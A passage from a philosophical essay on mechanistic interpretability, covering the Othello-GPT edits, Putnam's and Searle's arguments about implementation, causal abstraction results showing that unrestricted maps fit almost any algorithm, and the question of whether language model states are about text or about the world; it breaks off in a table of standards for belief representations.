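A system can also predict something very well without using the explanation that a scientist would give for it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits of planets around stars. It learned to predict the planets' positions accurately, including in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then asked whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, according to which the force between two bodies is

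F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The researchers tested for force by training the model a little further on a new task, predicting the force on a planet, rather than by using a probe. A model that already used Newton's law to predict orbits should need few examples to learn this. But the model's predictions were poor, and the formula the researchers found to fit them looked nothing like Newton's law. For a different sample of solar systems, they found a different formula.

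This makes sense given what the model was trained to do. A planet's recent positions show its speed and how its path is curving, which is enough to estimate where it will be next. The model may well represent position or speed, but the experiment counts against inferring from its accurate predictions that it represents force.

Vafa and colleagues applied the same method to Othello. After further training to output whole boards, a network often got squares wrong, but its mistaken boards still tended to have the same legal moves as the real ones. This is compatible with Nanda and colleagues' near-perfect probes, which show what someone can read from a network as it is. Further training instead shows what the network most readily builds on when it learns something new. For a network trained to find legal moves, that may be whichever differences between boards affect those moves.

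### Is the content idle?

The edits to Othello-GPT count most directly against the claim that describing what a state is about never adds anything to a list of causes and effects. Someone who knows which vectors mean "mine", "yours" and "empty" can use them to change a square in the network's internal state, then predict from the rules of Othello which moves the network will choose. This works even for boards that can't occur in a game, and it doesn't require tracing any weights. A complete causal description would give the same predictions, but it would take millions of multiplications and wouldn't explain why the results keep matching the rules of Othello.

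These results don't refute Ramsey's more limited eliminativism, and he can even use them. The network has to combine the states for several squares to find a legal move, so those states work much like the symbols on a robot's map, which Ramsey accepts as representations. The features that promote "Austin" in Claude 3.5 Haiku look more like the relays he has in mind, because they only need to make one word more likely, whereas the Texas features help select a capital.

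A deflationist such as Egan can also accept the results of every experiment. On this view, the vectors cause the network's moves, and "this disc is mine" is a gloss that connects the vectors to the game. The experiments show that it is a very good gloss, and better than "this disc is black" for explaining how the network finds its moves. They don't show that anything beyond the vectors, their effects and our interest in Othello makes the gloss true.

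Interpretivists have little reason to object either, because a description that correctly predicts the effects of thousands of edits identifies a real pattern in Dennett's sense. But that pattern includes what happens after an edit, so they can't look for it in ordinary behavior alone.

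## Whether one interpretation of the internal states is correct

If an edit to a network's activations has the effect that one interpretation predicts, a rival interpretation might predict the same effect. This can happen even with a single logic gate. Suppose a gate's output voltage is high only when both inputs are high.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is 1 and low is 0 | If high is 0 and low is 1 |
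|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high means 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If high means 0, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the same gate computes OR.

Whole circuits have the same ambiguity. The comparator in the chess program checks whether one number is larger than another. When it receives 3 and 2 (11 and 10 in binary), its output voltage is high. Someone who reads every high voltage as 0 and every low voltage as 1 will read the inputs as 0 and 1 (00 and 01) and the output as 0. On that reading, the circuit checks whether the first number is *at least as large* as the second. Its output is correct for every pair of numbers on either reading, and the program plays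 the same moves.

Engineers pick a convention and keep to it. It is less clear whether anything about the circuit itself makes one reading correct.

### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that the physical facts settle almost nothing about what an object computes. His argument is about finite automata, which are abstract machines with a limited number of states and rules for which state comes next. As Chalmers (1996) sets it out in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, it relies on three premises:

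1. An object implements an automaton if we can match its physical states to the automaton's states so that each physical state causes the one that the rules require.
2. An ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep affecting it.
3. We may treat any group of physical states as a single state.

Suppose an automaton alternates between A and B, and we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Call the rock's states in the seven minutes s₁ to s₇. These are all different, by the second premise. We may define *a* as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and *b* as "s₂, s₄ or s₆", by the third. The rock then goes through *abababa*, matching the automaton's ABABABA. Putnam adds that the rock's state, its surroundings and the laws of nature together determine its next state, so the transitions are causal. The same method works for any other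 automaton that takes no input, so the rock implements them all.

A rock can't take input or give output the way a computer does. Putnam therefore makes a weaker claim about automata with inputs and outputs, that anything with a given input-output behavior implements every automaton with that behavior. If he were right, nobody could discover which of several methods a language model uses to reach its answers, because it would be using all of them.

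### Searle's missing reader

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, John Searle reaches a similar conclusion with less detail. He claims that the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He thinks a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. His deeper objection is that 0s and 1s, unlike mass, are not physical properties. We could find an object in nature with the shape of a chair, but it would function as a chair only for someone who used it as one. Similarly, he thinks a circuit computes only for someone who assigns digits to its states.

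Searle uses this point against homuncular decomposition. A computer multiplies 6 by 8 by repeatedly adding 6 to itself. It does the addition in binary, and at the lowest level it only writes and erases 0s and 1s. Dennett thinks no homunculus remains at that level. Searle replies that the voltages count as 0s and 1s only if a homunculus outside the decomposition interprets them that way. An ordinary computer has a user who can do this, but a brain does not.

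Searle is right that physics doesn't determine which voltages count as 0 and which as 1. A description of the voltages therefore leaves open whether a circuit computes AND or OR, and a reader has to interpret it as one or the other. But in the chess program, the voltage leaving one gate affects the next gate whether or not anyone reads it. Because the circuit works without a reader, the regress of homunculi doesn't return.

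### What Chalmers's reply excludes

Chalmers replies to Putnam that an implementation also depends on what *would* have happened in other circumstances. If the weather had changed at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that belongs to neither *a* nor *b*. If the automaton also has states it doesn't reach on this run, such as a C that leads to a D, nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

He then shows that this reply is not enough. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably runs through a series of different states, and a dial, which stays wherever somebody sets it. Take any automaton that has no input. We can match the clock's states at the first dial setting to one run of the automaton, and its states at other settings to runs that start from the states not yet covered. The required statements about what would have happened are then all true, so the object implements every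 automaton of this kind.

To implement an automaton with inputs, an object also needs a memory that enters a different state for every possible series of inputs. If it also has a dial and the right input-output behavior, it implements every automaton with that behavior. Chalmers imagines one machine that outputs 0 for every input, and another that checks whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 anyway. If we add a dial and a list of past inputs to the first machine, it counts as implementing the prime checker.

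Chalmers's solution is to describe a computation by the states of its separate parts. Each part of the automaton must correspond to a different region of the object, and the parts must affect one another as the rules require. A machine with ten two-valued parts has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 overall states, and the object has to make the right transition from each. Very few objects do this for a complex automaton. Rocks don't, and neither do nails, which Searle mentions because someone could say one "computes" how far to go into a board from the force of the hammer.

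In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, in which every open system matches the trace of an automaton's run over a limited time. But a match with one run can't support a claim about what a network represents. Such a claim predicts what will happen when researchers change an activation, which a trace of the original run doesn't show.

### What remains undetermined

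The gate satisfies Chalmers's conditions whether we call it AND or OR, because either way it would give the right output for every combination of inputs.

Having two interpretations of the same circuit seems harmless. Suppose its inputs come from sensors on two elevator doors, each of which is high when its door is closed, and a high output lets the elevator move. One interpretation is that the elevator can move exactly when both doors are closed, and the other is that it must stay put exactly when at least one door is open. These are the same fact, so choosing between them is like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. A realist about representation can accept both, because they agree about how the elevator depends on the doors.

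Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* describes a less trivial case, a device that distinguishes three ranges of voltage. It emits a high voltage if both inputs are high, a low one if both are low, and a middle one otherwise. If only high voltages count as 1, the device computes AND. If middle voltages also count as 1, it computes OR. On both readings 1 stands for the higher voltages, so the difference does not come from swapping the labels.

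Shagrir combines this device with a similar one that computes AND on both readings. A chain of four devices can then compute AND, AND, AND, AND on one reading and AND, OR, AND, OR on the other. He argues that one could add more devices to build a system that implements two very complex automata at once. Chalmers accepts that this is possible, and even that one physical object could have two minds.

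One of these readings can be more informative, depending on what the device is connected to. If the next component reacts only to whether the voltage is above the upper threshold, the difference between low and middle voltages has no further effect, and the AND reading describes the distinction the system uses. If later components react to both thresholds, the system is doing two computations, and both descriptions are true.

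### Causal abstraction

People who interpret a neural network have more freedom than people who interpret a gate. They choose the labels, but they also choose which combinations of activations to label. Causal abstraction is a formal test of whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, apply it to a task with four items. The answer is "yes" if both the first pair and the second pair match, or if neither does. One algorithm for this is

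L = (x₁ = x₂), R = (x₃ = x₄), answer = (L = R).

Given *circle, circle, square, star*, L is true and R is false, so the answer is "no". Given *circle, star, square, square*, L is false. If we put this value of L into the first calculation, L and R are both false, and the answer changes to "yes".

To test a network, researchers run it on both inputs and copy whatever they think stores L from the second run into the first. If the network now outputs "yes", it matches the algorithm's prediction. They repeat this with many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree.

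A network may spread L over many neurons, so researchers first rewrite the activations with a reversible function φ. In the earlier example with two neurons, whose activations were c + m and c − m, φ turns the activations (4, 2) into c = 3 and m = 1. If c is 5 in another run, copying that value into this run gives c = 5 and m = 1, and reversing φ gives the activations (6, 4). Geiger and colleagues developed a method that trains φ until the swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts.

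In this example φ is linear, since it only adds, subtracts and divides by a constant. Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them.

### Any algorithm in almost any network

Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any reversible function, the test excludes almost nothing. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts can.
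2. In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
3. In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Under these assumptions, some φ makes the network pass the test perfectly for *any* algorithm that performs the task. The theorem covers swaps of values that come from actual inputs, the kind researchers normally use. Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable but note that the second and third can fail.

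The second assumption means that the activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map φ can compute from them the value each of the algorithm's variables would have. After the swap, φ can select activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires, and the third assumption ensures that such activations exist. The map then does the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

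Chalmers's input memory causes much the same problem. His solution was to require separate parts, but researchers can define the parts however they like if φ is unrestricted.

This is as much a problem for deflationists such as Egan as for realists. If a network implements every algorithm for its task, the computational structure that deflationists consider real isn't a single definite thing either.

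Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily researchers could find such maps in practice, using reversible neural networks as φ. On the matching task, linear maps became much less accurate in the third layer of a small trained network, which suggests that the network stores L and R mainly in earlier layers. With nonlinear maps, the difference between layers disappeared. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even on an untrained network with random weights.

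They then tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on identifying which of two people in a text receives something. The algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. Of the model sizes they discuss, only the two larger ones, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task, but nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size. With an eight-layer map, accuracy was nearly perfect throughout the training of the 410-million-parameter model, although the model began to manage the task only after about 3,000 steps. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network performs the task.

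The maps did not always succeed. One algorithm for the matching task copies the first item and does everything else in one step. Its accuracy stayed around 50% whichever kind of map Sutter and colleagues used. They think their φ was too small, and a perfect map can exist even when it is hard to find.

### Many explanations of one small network

Would it help to use a network so small that researchers can check every possibility? Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Different algorithms can do this, for example

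(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B), or

(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A).

Méloux and colleagues tried every way of deleting neurons and connections from a network that computes XOR, and found 85 subnetworks that still computed it perfectly. On average, each subnetwork had 535.8 consistent ways to assign logic gates to its neurons, for a total of 45,543. This total excludes interpretations that differ only in swapping 0 and 1, because the researchers fixed that choice by convention. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. They found 159, including some for each algorithm, all with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

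No network had exactly one interpretation. As the size of each hidden layer rose from two neurons to five, the median number of subnetwork interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer interpretations, though the decline leveled off after four functions.

Some of these interpretations are compatible. A subnetwork that can compute XOR when the rest of the network is removed may not compute it alone in the complete network. The network may also have several ways of computing XOR.

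The many interpretations of a single subnetwork are harder to explain away. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we count both 1 and 2 as true, and AND if we count only 2 as true. This is a version of Shagrir's device that can easily arise in a trained network. The best description may be that the neuron adds, and the interpretations may disagree because the researchers allowed only logic gates.

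Méloux and colleagues consider choosing the simplest explanation, but doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject one algorithm in favor of an entirely different one. They also ask whether we need a unique explanation. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. A researcher who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise accept several explanations.

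### Interpretable features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders might reveal a network's own parts, since they don't start from a candidate algorithm. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the randomized models. A language model then described what activated each feature, and they measured how well it could use the description to recognize the words that activate the feature.

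Descriptions of features from random models often scored about as well as those from trained models, especially for the larger sizes. In a control, the researchers gave a word a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that random models yield interpretable features because they still respond to the same word in similar ways. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "doctor" in a network that has learned nothing about doctors.

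Heap and colleagues also calculated the entropy of the tokens that activate each feature, and this measure did distinguish trained models from random ones. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features there were more abstract. In random models, entropy was usually lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers.

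Heap and colleagues conclude only that a good average score is weak evidence that autoencoders find something of interest in trained models. Realists such as Yetman also have a principled reason to treat the random models differently from trained ones. The random models' features carry information about words, but the models don't do anything successfully that this information could help explain.

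Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. They fixed or restricted parts of it at random values and trained the rest on activations from ordinary models. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. The fully trained autoencoders did no better on a causal test of whether researchers can use the features to make targeted edits, scoring 0.72 compared with 0.73 for the partly random versions.

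One of the restricted versions had more freedom to learn than this suggests. Each feature's direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to a random starting direction r. If a real feature has a direction t at right angles to r, the autoencoder can use 0.8r + 0.6t, which has a similarity of 0.6 to t. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity close to 0.

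A second experiment avoided this problem because the true features were known. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations by combining 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%. A list of features can therefore be mostly wrong and still reproduce activations fairly well.

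### Simple maps

The most common way to narrow the choice is to allow only linear maps, which has some basis in how networks work. A layer's neurons begin by computing weighted sums, so they can read linearly stored information in a single step. But they then apply a nonlinear function, so a network can also use information that no weighted sum reveals. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly. Allowing only linear maps may miss this information, but allowing any map lets researchers find whatever they were looking for. This is the dilemma in the paper's title, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

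Sutter and colleagues' results suggest a reason, beyond taste, to prefer simpler maps. As the 410-million-parameter model learned its task, progressively simpler maps began to work, and the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own. The most complex maps already worked before training, so they could not detect what training had changed in the network. The researchers say this inclines them toward linear maps, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so even they may add something that the network lacks.

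Dennett's test for real patterns gives a reason to count the map's complexity. If describing the map φ takes as many bits as listing the network's response to every swap, the algorithm hasn't shortened the description of the network. The exact limit on complexity would still be a choice, but the choice would matter little if one map took a few numbers to describe and its rival took millions.

Considering only linear maps still doesn't settle which labels to use. If a direction represents "plural", the opposite direction represents "singular", and both are equally linear. As with the elevator doors, nothing seems to depend on which one we choose.

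### What later layers respond to

How later layers use a state is a fact about the network, independent of the researcher's interests. But the swaps in causal abstraction already test how later layers respond, and random networks still passed. The weakness is in the edit, because when φ combines values from two runs and turns them back into activations, it may produce a pattern that the network never produces by itself. Later layers may respond to this pattern as the algorithm predicts even though they ignore the edited variable in ordinary use, much as an edit can activate a dormant pathway.

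A better test would be to check whether the edited activations resemble ordinary ones, and whether natural differences in the variable they supposedly represent have the same effect as the edits. Researchers have to decide how close the resemblance must be, but the network's response doesn't depend on that decision.

### New inputs and other networks

Sutter and colleagues also trained φ on texts with one set of names and tested it on texts with different names. Accuracy was low, so the map had apparently learned something about the training names instead of a general variable for the order of names.

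Putnam's argument about the rock has a similar defect. *Caio Petroncini's Shortform* points out that engineers fix which voltages count as which bits before a program runs, while Putnam has to know what the rock did before he can say which state was which. An interpretation fixed in advance can fail, so its success is informative. The Othello edits are impressive because they worked on boards that can't occur in a game, where the interpretation could have failed.

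Whether a fixed map works on a new input depends on the map and the network, but researchers choose which inputs to try. A map can pass an easy test by chance or because the new inputs are too similar to the old ones. New inputs also can't show whether a gate computes AND or OR, because both interpretations fit the gate's behavior on every input.

Agreement between separately trained networks is another kind of evidence. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, argues that if networks discover real patterns, different architectures should converge on them. Seven different language models all learned the board layout in Othello, which is some evidence of this. Researchers can't produce such agreement just by preferring one description. But networks can also agree because they share training data or because their inputs already have a certain structure, as the word features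 in random models show. And a network could represent something in a way that no other network does, so disagreement wouldn't prove an interpretation wrong.

The tools can also give different results for a single network. Korznikov and colleagues cite findings that autoencoders are very sensitive to their random starting values, so two of them may produce different features from the same activations. To compare two networks, researchers need a map from one network's activations to the other's. If any map is allowed, any two networks that give each input its own pattern of activations will match perfectly, whatever they have learned. A match is therefore informative only if the map is simple.

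## Whether an internal state can be wrong, and what it is about

Suppose researchers agree on which state of an image-recognition network they are studying and on how later layers respond to it. The state is active for every picture of a horse and for some pictures of cows at night. The natural interpretation seems to be that the state means "horse" and that the network sometimes mistakes a cow for one. The state could also mean "horse or cow at night", in which case its activation for those cows is not a mistake.

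Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the rival content joins two conditions with "or". If a state means whatever causes it, then it has the rival content, since horses and cows at night both cause it. The same reasoning applies to every other apparent mistake, so on this theory a state can never be wrong. Yet the possibility of error is part of what distinguishes a map from tree rings. Causes also come in chains. Landau and Keren point out that an animal reflects a pattern of light, which forms an image in the eye, which leads to activity in the brain. Causation alone doesn't determine which of these the activity is about.

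### Correlation

Measuring the correlation precisely makes the problem worse. Suppose the network receives 1,000 pictures, of which 100 show horses and 20 show cows at night, and the state is active for exactly these 120. The state then carries 0.39 bits of mutual information about whether the picture shows a horse, but 0.53 bits about whether it shows a horse or a cow at night. If we assign the state whichever content correlates best with it, that content will always include the mistakes.

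Fred Dretske proposed that a state's content depends on the information it carries when the system finishes learning to use it. If the learner met only horses while learning, a later activation by a cow would count as an error. But a cow at night would also have activated the state during learning if the learner had met one, so it is unclear why it should matter that the learner didn't.

Fodor's own answer is to check whether one of the two causal links depends on the other. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* illustrates this with a mule painted to look like a zebra, which makes people think of zebras only because real zebras do. Likewise, if horses stopped activating the network's state, cows at night would presumably stop activating it too, whereas with sharper pictures the cows could stop activating it while horses still did. The state would therefore be about horses.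 But if the network detects dark, blurry animals through a separate pathway, either link could survive without the other, and Fodor's test would favor "horse or cow at night".

### Mistakes that look like polysemanticity

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between an AI alignment researcher and a philosopher, argues that most interpretability research has not dealt with misrepresentation. If a feature's function is to represent only horses, but it sometimes activates on other things by mistake, researchers who label it by the inputs that activate it will think it is polysemantic. Some neurons that appear polysemantic may therefore represent only one thing, with occasional errors.

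Comments below the dialogue add two complications. If a sparse autoencoder's feature for cats is also active for raccoons, the mistake may be in the researchers' tool, and the model itself may have no state that confuses the two animals. Or the model may have such a state but correct the mistake in a later layer, in which case only a part of the model is wrong.

Another commenter doubts that parts of a network need such clearly defined functions. Suppose one unit is active for horses and cows at night, and another is active for horses and submarines. A later unit that is active only when both of these are active will respond to horses alone. It would be odd to call the first unit mistaken about cows, since the network recognizes horses perfectly and training would not push the unit to become more selective.

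In Harding's test for misrepresentation, a researcher corrects a state and checks whether the output improves. The test can show that the state caused a bad output, but the researcher has to decide beforehand which state would have been correct.

### Failed predictions

One reply to the dialogue is that we can judge whether a perception is mistaken by the predictions it leads to. If the "horse" state makes an observer expect brown fur or black and white patches with 50% probability each, then "horse or cow at night" describes the state accurately. If the observer confidently expects a horse and a flashlight reveals a cow, the observer was wrong. John is sympathetic to a related view, that beliefs are about future observations.

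The reply doesn't depend on facts about evolution or training. The commenter considers this an advantage, because people can be wrong about whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet even if the difference never mattered to their ancestors' survival.

But a prediction needs content too. The expectation of brown fur is another internal state, and someone could reinterpret it as an expectation of "brown fur, or patches that looked brown in the dark". To prevent this, there must be a way to check the expectation that needs no further interpretation. Training a language model provides such a check, because the model gives every possible next token a probability and the text contains one particular token. If the model gave that token a probability of 1%, its loss is −log₂ 0.01 ≈ 6.6 bits, however anyone interprets its states. The error is well defined, but it is an error about the text. If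 the model predicts "neighed" and the text has "mooed", the model is wrong about the next word, whatever animal was in the field.

How later layers use a state can also narrow down its content. If they use it to raise the probability of "saddle", "rider" and "neighed", but never of "milk", the state functions as a sign of a horse. Landau and Keren regard this use as one of the things that fix content. But it can't always settle the content, because a state used only to predict "hooves" works equally well as a sign of a horse and as a sign of either animal.

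### The function a state was selected for

In teleosemantics, a state's content depends on its function. Like Lycan, its supporters hold that a part's function is what selection favored it for, so a stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, though it fails to perform it. Ruth Millikan and, in later work, Dretske apply this idea to representations. If a state has the function of indicating horses, it misrepresents when a cow activates it.

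This gives a standard of error that doesn't depend on an interpreter. It does less to establish whether a state is a representation, since a gun's firing pin also has a function, and Ramsey denies that the pin represents anything.

Supporters also disagree about which function a state has. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the philosopher Karen Neander holds that a toad's prey detector represents small, dark, moving objects. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) follows Shea in saying that a frog's detector represents flies or food, because these explain why the habit of snapping at small, dark, moving objects survived. An animal that snaps at a small, dark, moving plastic pellet is wrong on Shea's view, but its detector is right on Neander's. By Neander's reasoning, the network's state could correctly represent a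 horse-like outline even when the animal is a cow.

A commenter on the dialogue raises a case where no ancestor of the observer ever saw a cow at night. Selection could not have removed the response, so it is hard to say that the response goes against the state's function. The commenter suggests looking at future selection instead. If a friend says, "That was a cow; you can tell from the horns," and the response then disappears, the response was a mistake. But this makes a state's present content depend on later events. If two people have identical responses to the same cow and only one of them has an observant friend, only that person would have made a mistake.

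### Selection by gradient descent

Gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, changes each weight w by a small step that reduces the loss L:

w_new = w − η ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. Goldstein and Levinstein compare this with natural selection, because weights that reduce errors tend to persist. Mutations are random and the steps of gradient descent are not, but they think this doesn't matter, since both processes establish a difference between doing something well and doing it badly.

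Suppose a language model has a "horse" state that raises the probability of "neighed" from 1% to 25% where that is the next word. The loss on that word falls from 6.6 bits to 2, so training tends to strengthen the weights that activate the state in such texts. If the state also activates when a text describes a shape in the dark that turns out to be a cow, it raises the probability of the wrong words, and training tends to weaken the weights that activated it there. In this sense, a state has the function of indicating a property if training built or kept it *because* its correlation with that property lowered the loss. If the training data contains no cows at night, training does not correct the state's response to them, and the commenter's difficulty still applies.

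This kind of evidence isn't in the finished network. A researcher would need to find out which examples shaped the state, for instance by saving copies of the network during training and checking which ones strengthened the state.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random weights happen to match a trained model's exactly. The two models give the same answers to every question, but Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the untrained one represents nothing, because it has no history of selection to give its states functions. The case is a version of Donald Davidson's "Swampman", a perfect copy of a person that lightning accidentally creates in a swamp. Shea also accepts that such a copy would lack settled content at first, but thinks it would acquire content as it learned from feedback. Probes and interventions would give identical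 results on the two models, so if content depends on history, these tools can't show by themselves that a state has content.

### Whether the states answer to text or to truth

Even if training is a kind of selection, it may select for the wrong thing. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, give an argument about belief:

1. A belief is defective if it is false. Imagining is different, since there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that one is the head chef of a French restaurant.
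2. Pretraining, in which a model learns only to predict text, adjusts the internal states to give the next token the right probability.
3. So the states are defective only if they contribute to wrong probabilities, and being false is not in itself a defect.
4. So none of them are beliefs.

They grant for the sake of argument that the states represent the world, and even that a language model might contain a detailed model of it. But a simpler, false picture of the world that made the text easier to predict would still be doing what it was supposed to do.

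*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* describes a hypothetical case in which Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people keep writing "Warsaw". A model that completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" is then wrong about Poland but right about what people write, which is what pretraining rewards.

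*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that the activation vectors and features of pretrained models represent facts about which words appear together (co-occurrence statistics). This conclusion is about content in general, not only belief. The paper also argues that a model can have competence relevant to the world, and even understanding, without states that are about the world.

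Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions taken from the main theories of representation, though perhaps to different degrees. The conditions are that a state carries information about the world, affects behavior, takes part in recognizable reasoning, belongs to a structure that mirrors what it represents, and results from selection. They argue that even a robot vacuum cleaner might meet some of these to some degree. They leave open whether language models have beliefs and desires, since those also require stable dispositions to act.

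One reply to the argument from training is that representing the world can be a means of predicting text. For example, someone who has to predict the next word of a physics textbook would benefit from knowing some physics. Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from a process with hidden states, and the activations came to have the same geometric arrangement as the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to those states. So a network that sees only the output of a process can learn to track what produces it.

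### The parallel with evolution

A model's states need not be about text just because training rewards predicting text. Natural selection favors whatever helps organisms reproduce, but that doesn't make every state in a frog's brain about having offspring. The frog has a state that helps it reproduce by helping it catch flies.

The parallel also answers part of Hofweber and colleagues' argument, because evolution doesn't select for truth for its own sake either. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention animals that err on the side of caution about predators. Suppose that fleeing from nothing uses 1 unit of an animal's energy, and that failing to flee from a predator does as much harm as losing 100 units. If p is the probability that a predator is near, the animal should flee whenever 100p > 1 − p, or p > 1/101. An alarm that is false 95 times out of 100 is therefore still useful, but those 95 alarms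 are false, and they are about predators. So a process that favors usefulness can produce states that are true or false about something else. Anyone who denies that pretrained models have beliefs because truth is only a means to an end for them would have to explain why human beliefs are different.

But the parallel doesn't show that a pretrained model's states are about the world. If someone replaced every fly with a plastic pellet, the frog would starve, so flies explain why its detector is useful. If Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and nobody wrote about it, the model would predict text just as well. The model's state may be useful because of the real capital, or only because of the pattern in people's writing.

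Othello-GPT is an easier case because the list of moves determines the board, so an internal state can't track one without tracking the other. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore claim only that pretraining can give states content beyond language, at least in limited domains like this one. A skeptic could still say that the board is just a complicated property of the list of moves.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* proposes an experiment to test whether a model relies on real geographical relations or on word statistics. People may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. Researchers could adjust a model's states to match the real capitals more closely, and separately to match the cities that people mention most. If a pretrained model relies on the real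 relation between countries and capitals at some layer, the first change should improve its predictions of text more. Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment. When they pushed the states for cities away from the cities' true coordinates, two models became much worse at naming the right country. But they didn't compare this with changes based on word statistics, and they scored the models on geography rather than on predicting text, which was all the models had learned to do.

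Some states can't be about things in the world in any simple way. A model can have a feature for Santa Claus, but no one could have selected it for its correlation with the real Santa Claus, because he doesn't exist. A commenter on the dialogue points out that someone who thinks Santa is green and furry will make bad predictions about what other people say. An account based on text or culture handles this case well, so someone who thinks the "Warsaw" state is about a city may still need a different account for other states.

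### What fine-tuning changes

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further, often by having people compare its answers and making the preferred kind more likely. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if people prefer accurate answers, the model's states can acquire truth as a standard and become beliefs. They think the same could happen if a model receives input from a camera, or if its developers choose the pretraining texts because they are true. Texts that only happened to be true would not be enough.

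Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that fine-tuning, a "relatively marginal procedure", could determine whether a model's states have content, since pretraining accounts for most of what models can do. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how capable a system is and whether its states have content are separate matters, because simple animals have states with content. This is a fair reply about models as a whole, but a doubt remains about particular states. If fine-tuning never affected the "Warsaw" state, it is hard to see how it gave that state a new function.

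A more serious problem is that people can reward only what they believe is true. If all the raters think Warsaw is still the capital, they will reward "Warsaw". Hofweber and colleagues raise this doubt about their own proposal, and *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations toward human beliefs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, similarly objects that language models derive their connection to the world from the raters.

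People also learn from other people's beliefs. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it. A schoolchild whose teacher rewards the answer "Warsaw" has a belief about Poland, not about the teacher. So learning from other people's beliefs can't be enough to make a state *about* those beliefs. Cojocariu would reply that the child encountered the world before learning any words, while the model did not.

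The answer may also depend on how the feedback arises. The facts affect the reward if a rater checks a government record before scoring an answer, but not if the rater relies on memory. In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robots whose training combines images, language and records of movement. Some of the robots' internal states persist because they help the robot choose successful actions, so the world affects training more directly.

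### Beliefs and truth directions

The research on truth directions offers a way to look for states that answer to truth. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, draw on experiments that show the limits of relying on any one of their four conditions for belief. For a truth direction, the conditions come to roughly this:

| Condition | What it requires of a truth direction |
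|---|---|
| Accuracy | Statements with high projections are mostly true. |
| Coherence | A statement and its negation don't both have high projections. |
| Uniformity | The same direction works for different subjects and kinds of sentences. |
| Use | The model's output depends on the projection in the appropriate way. |

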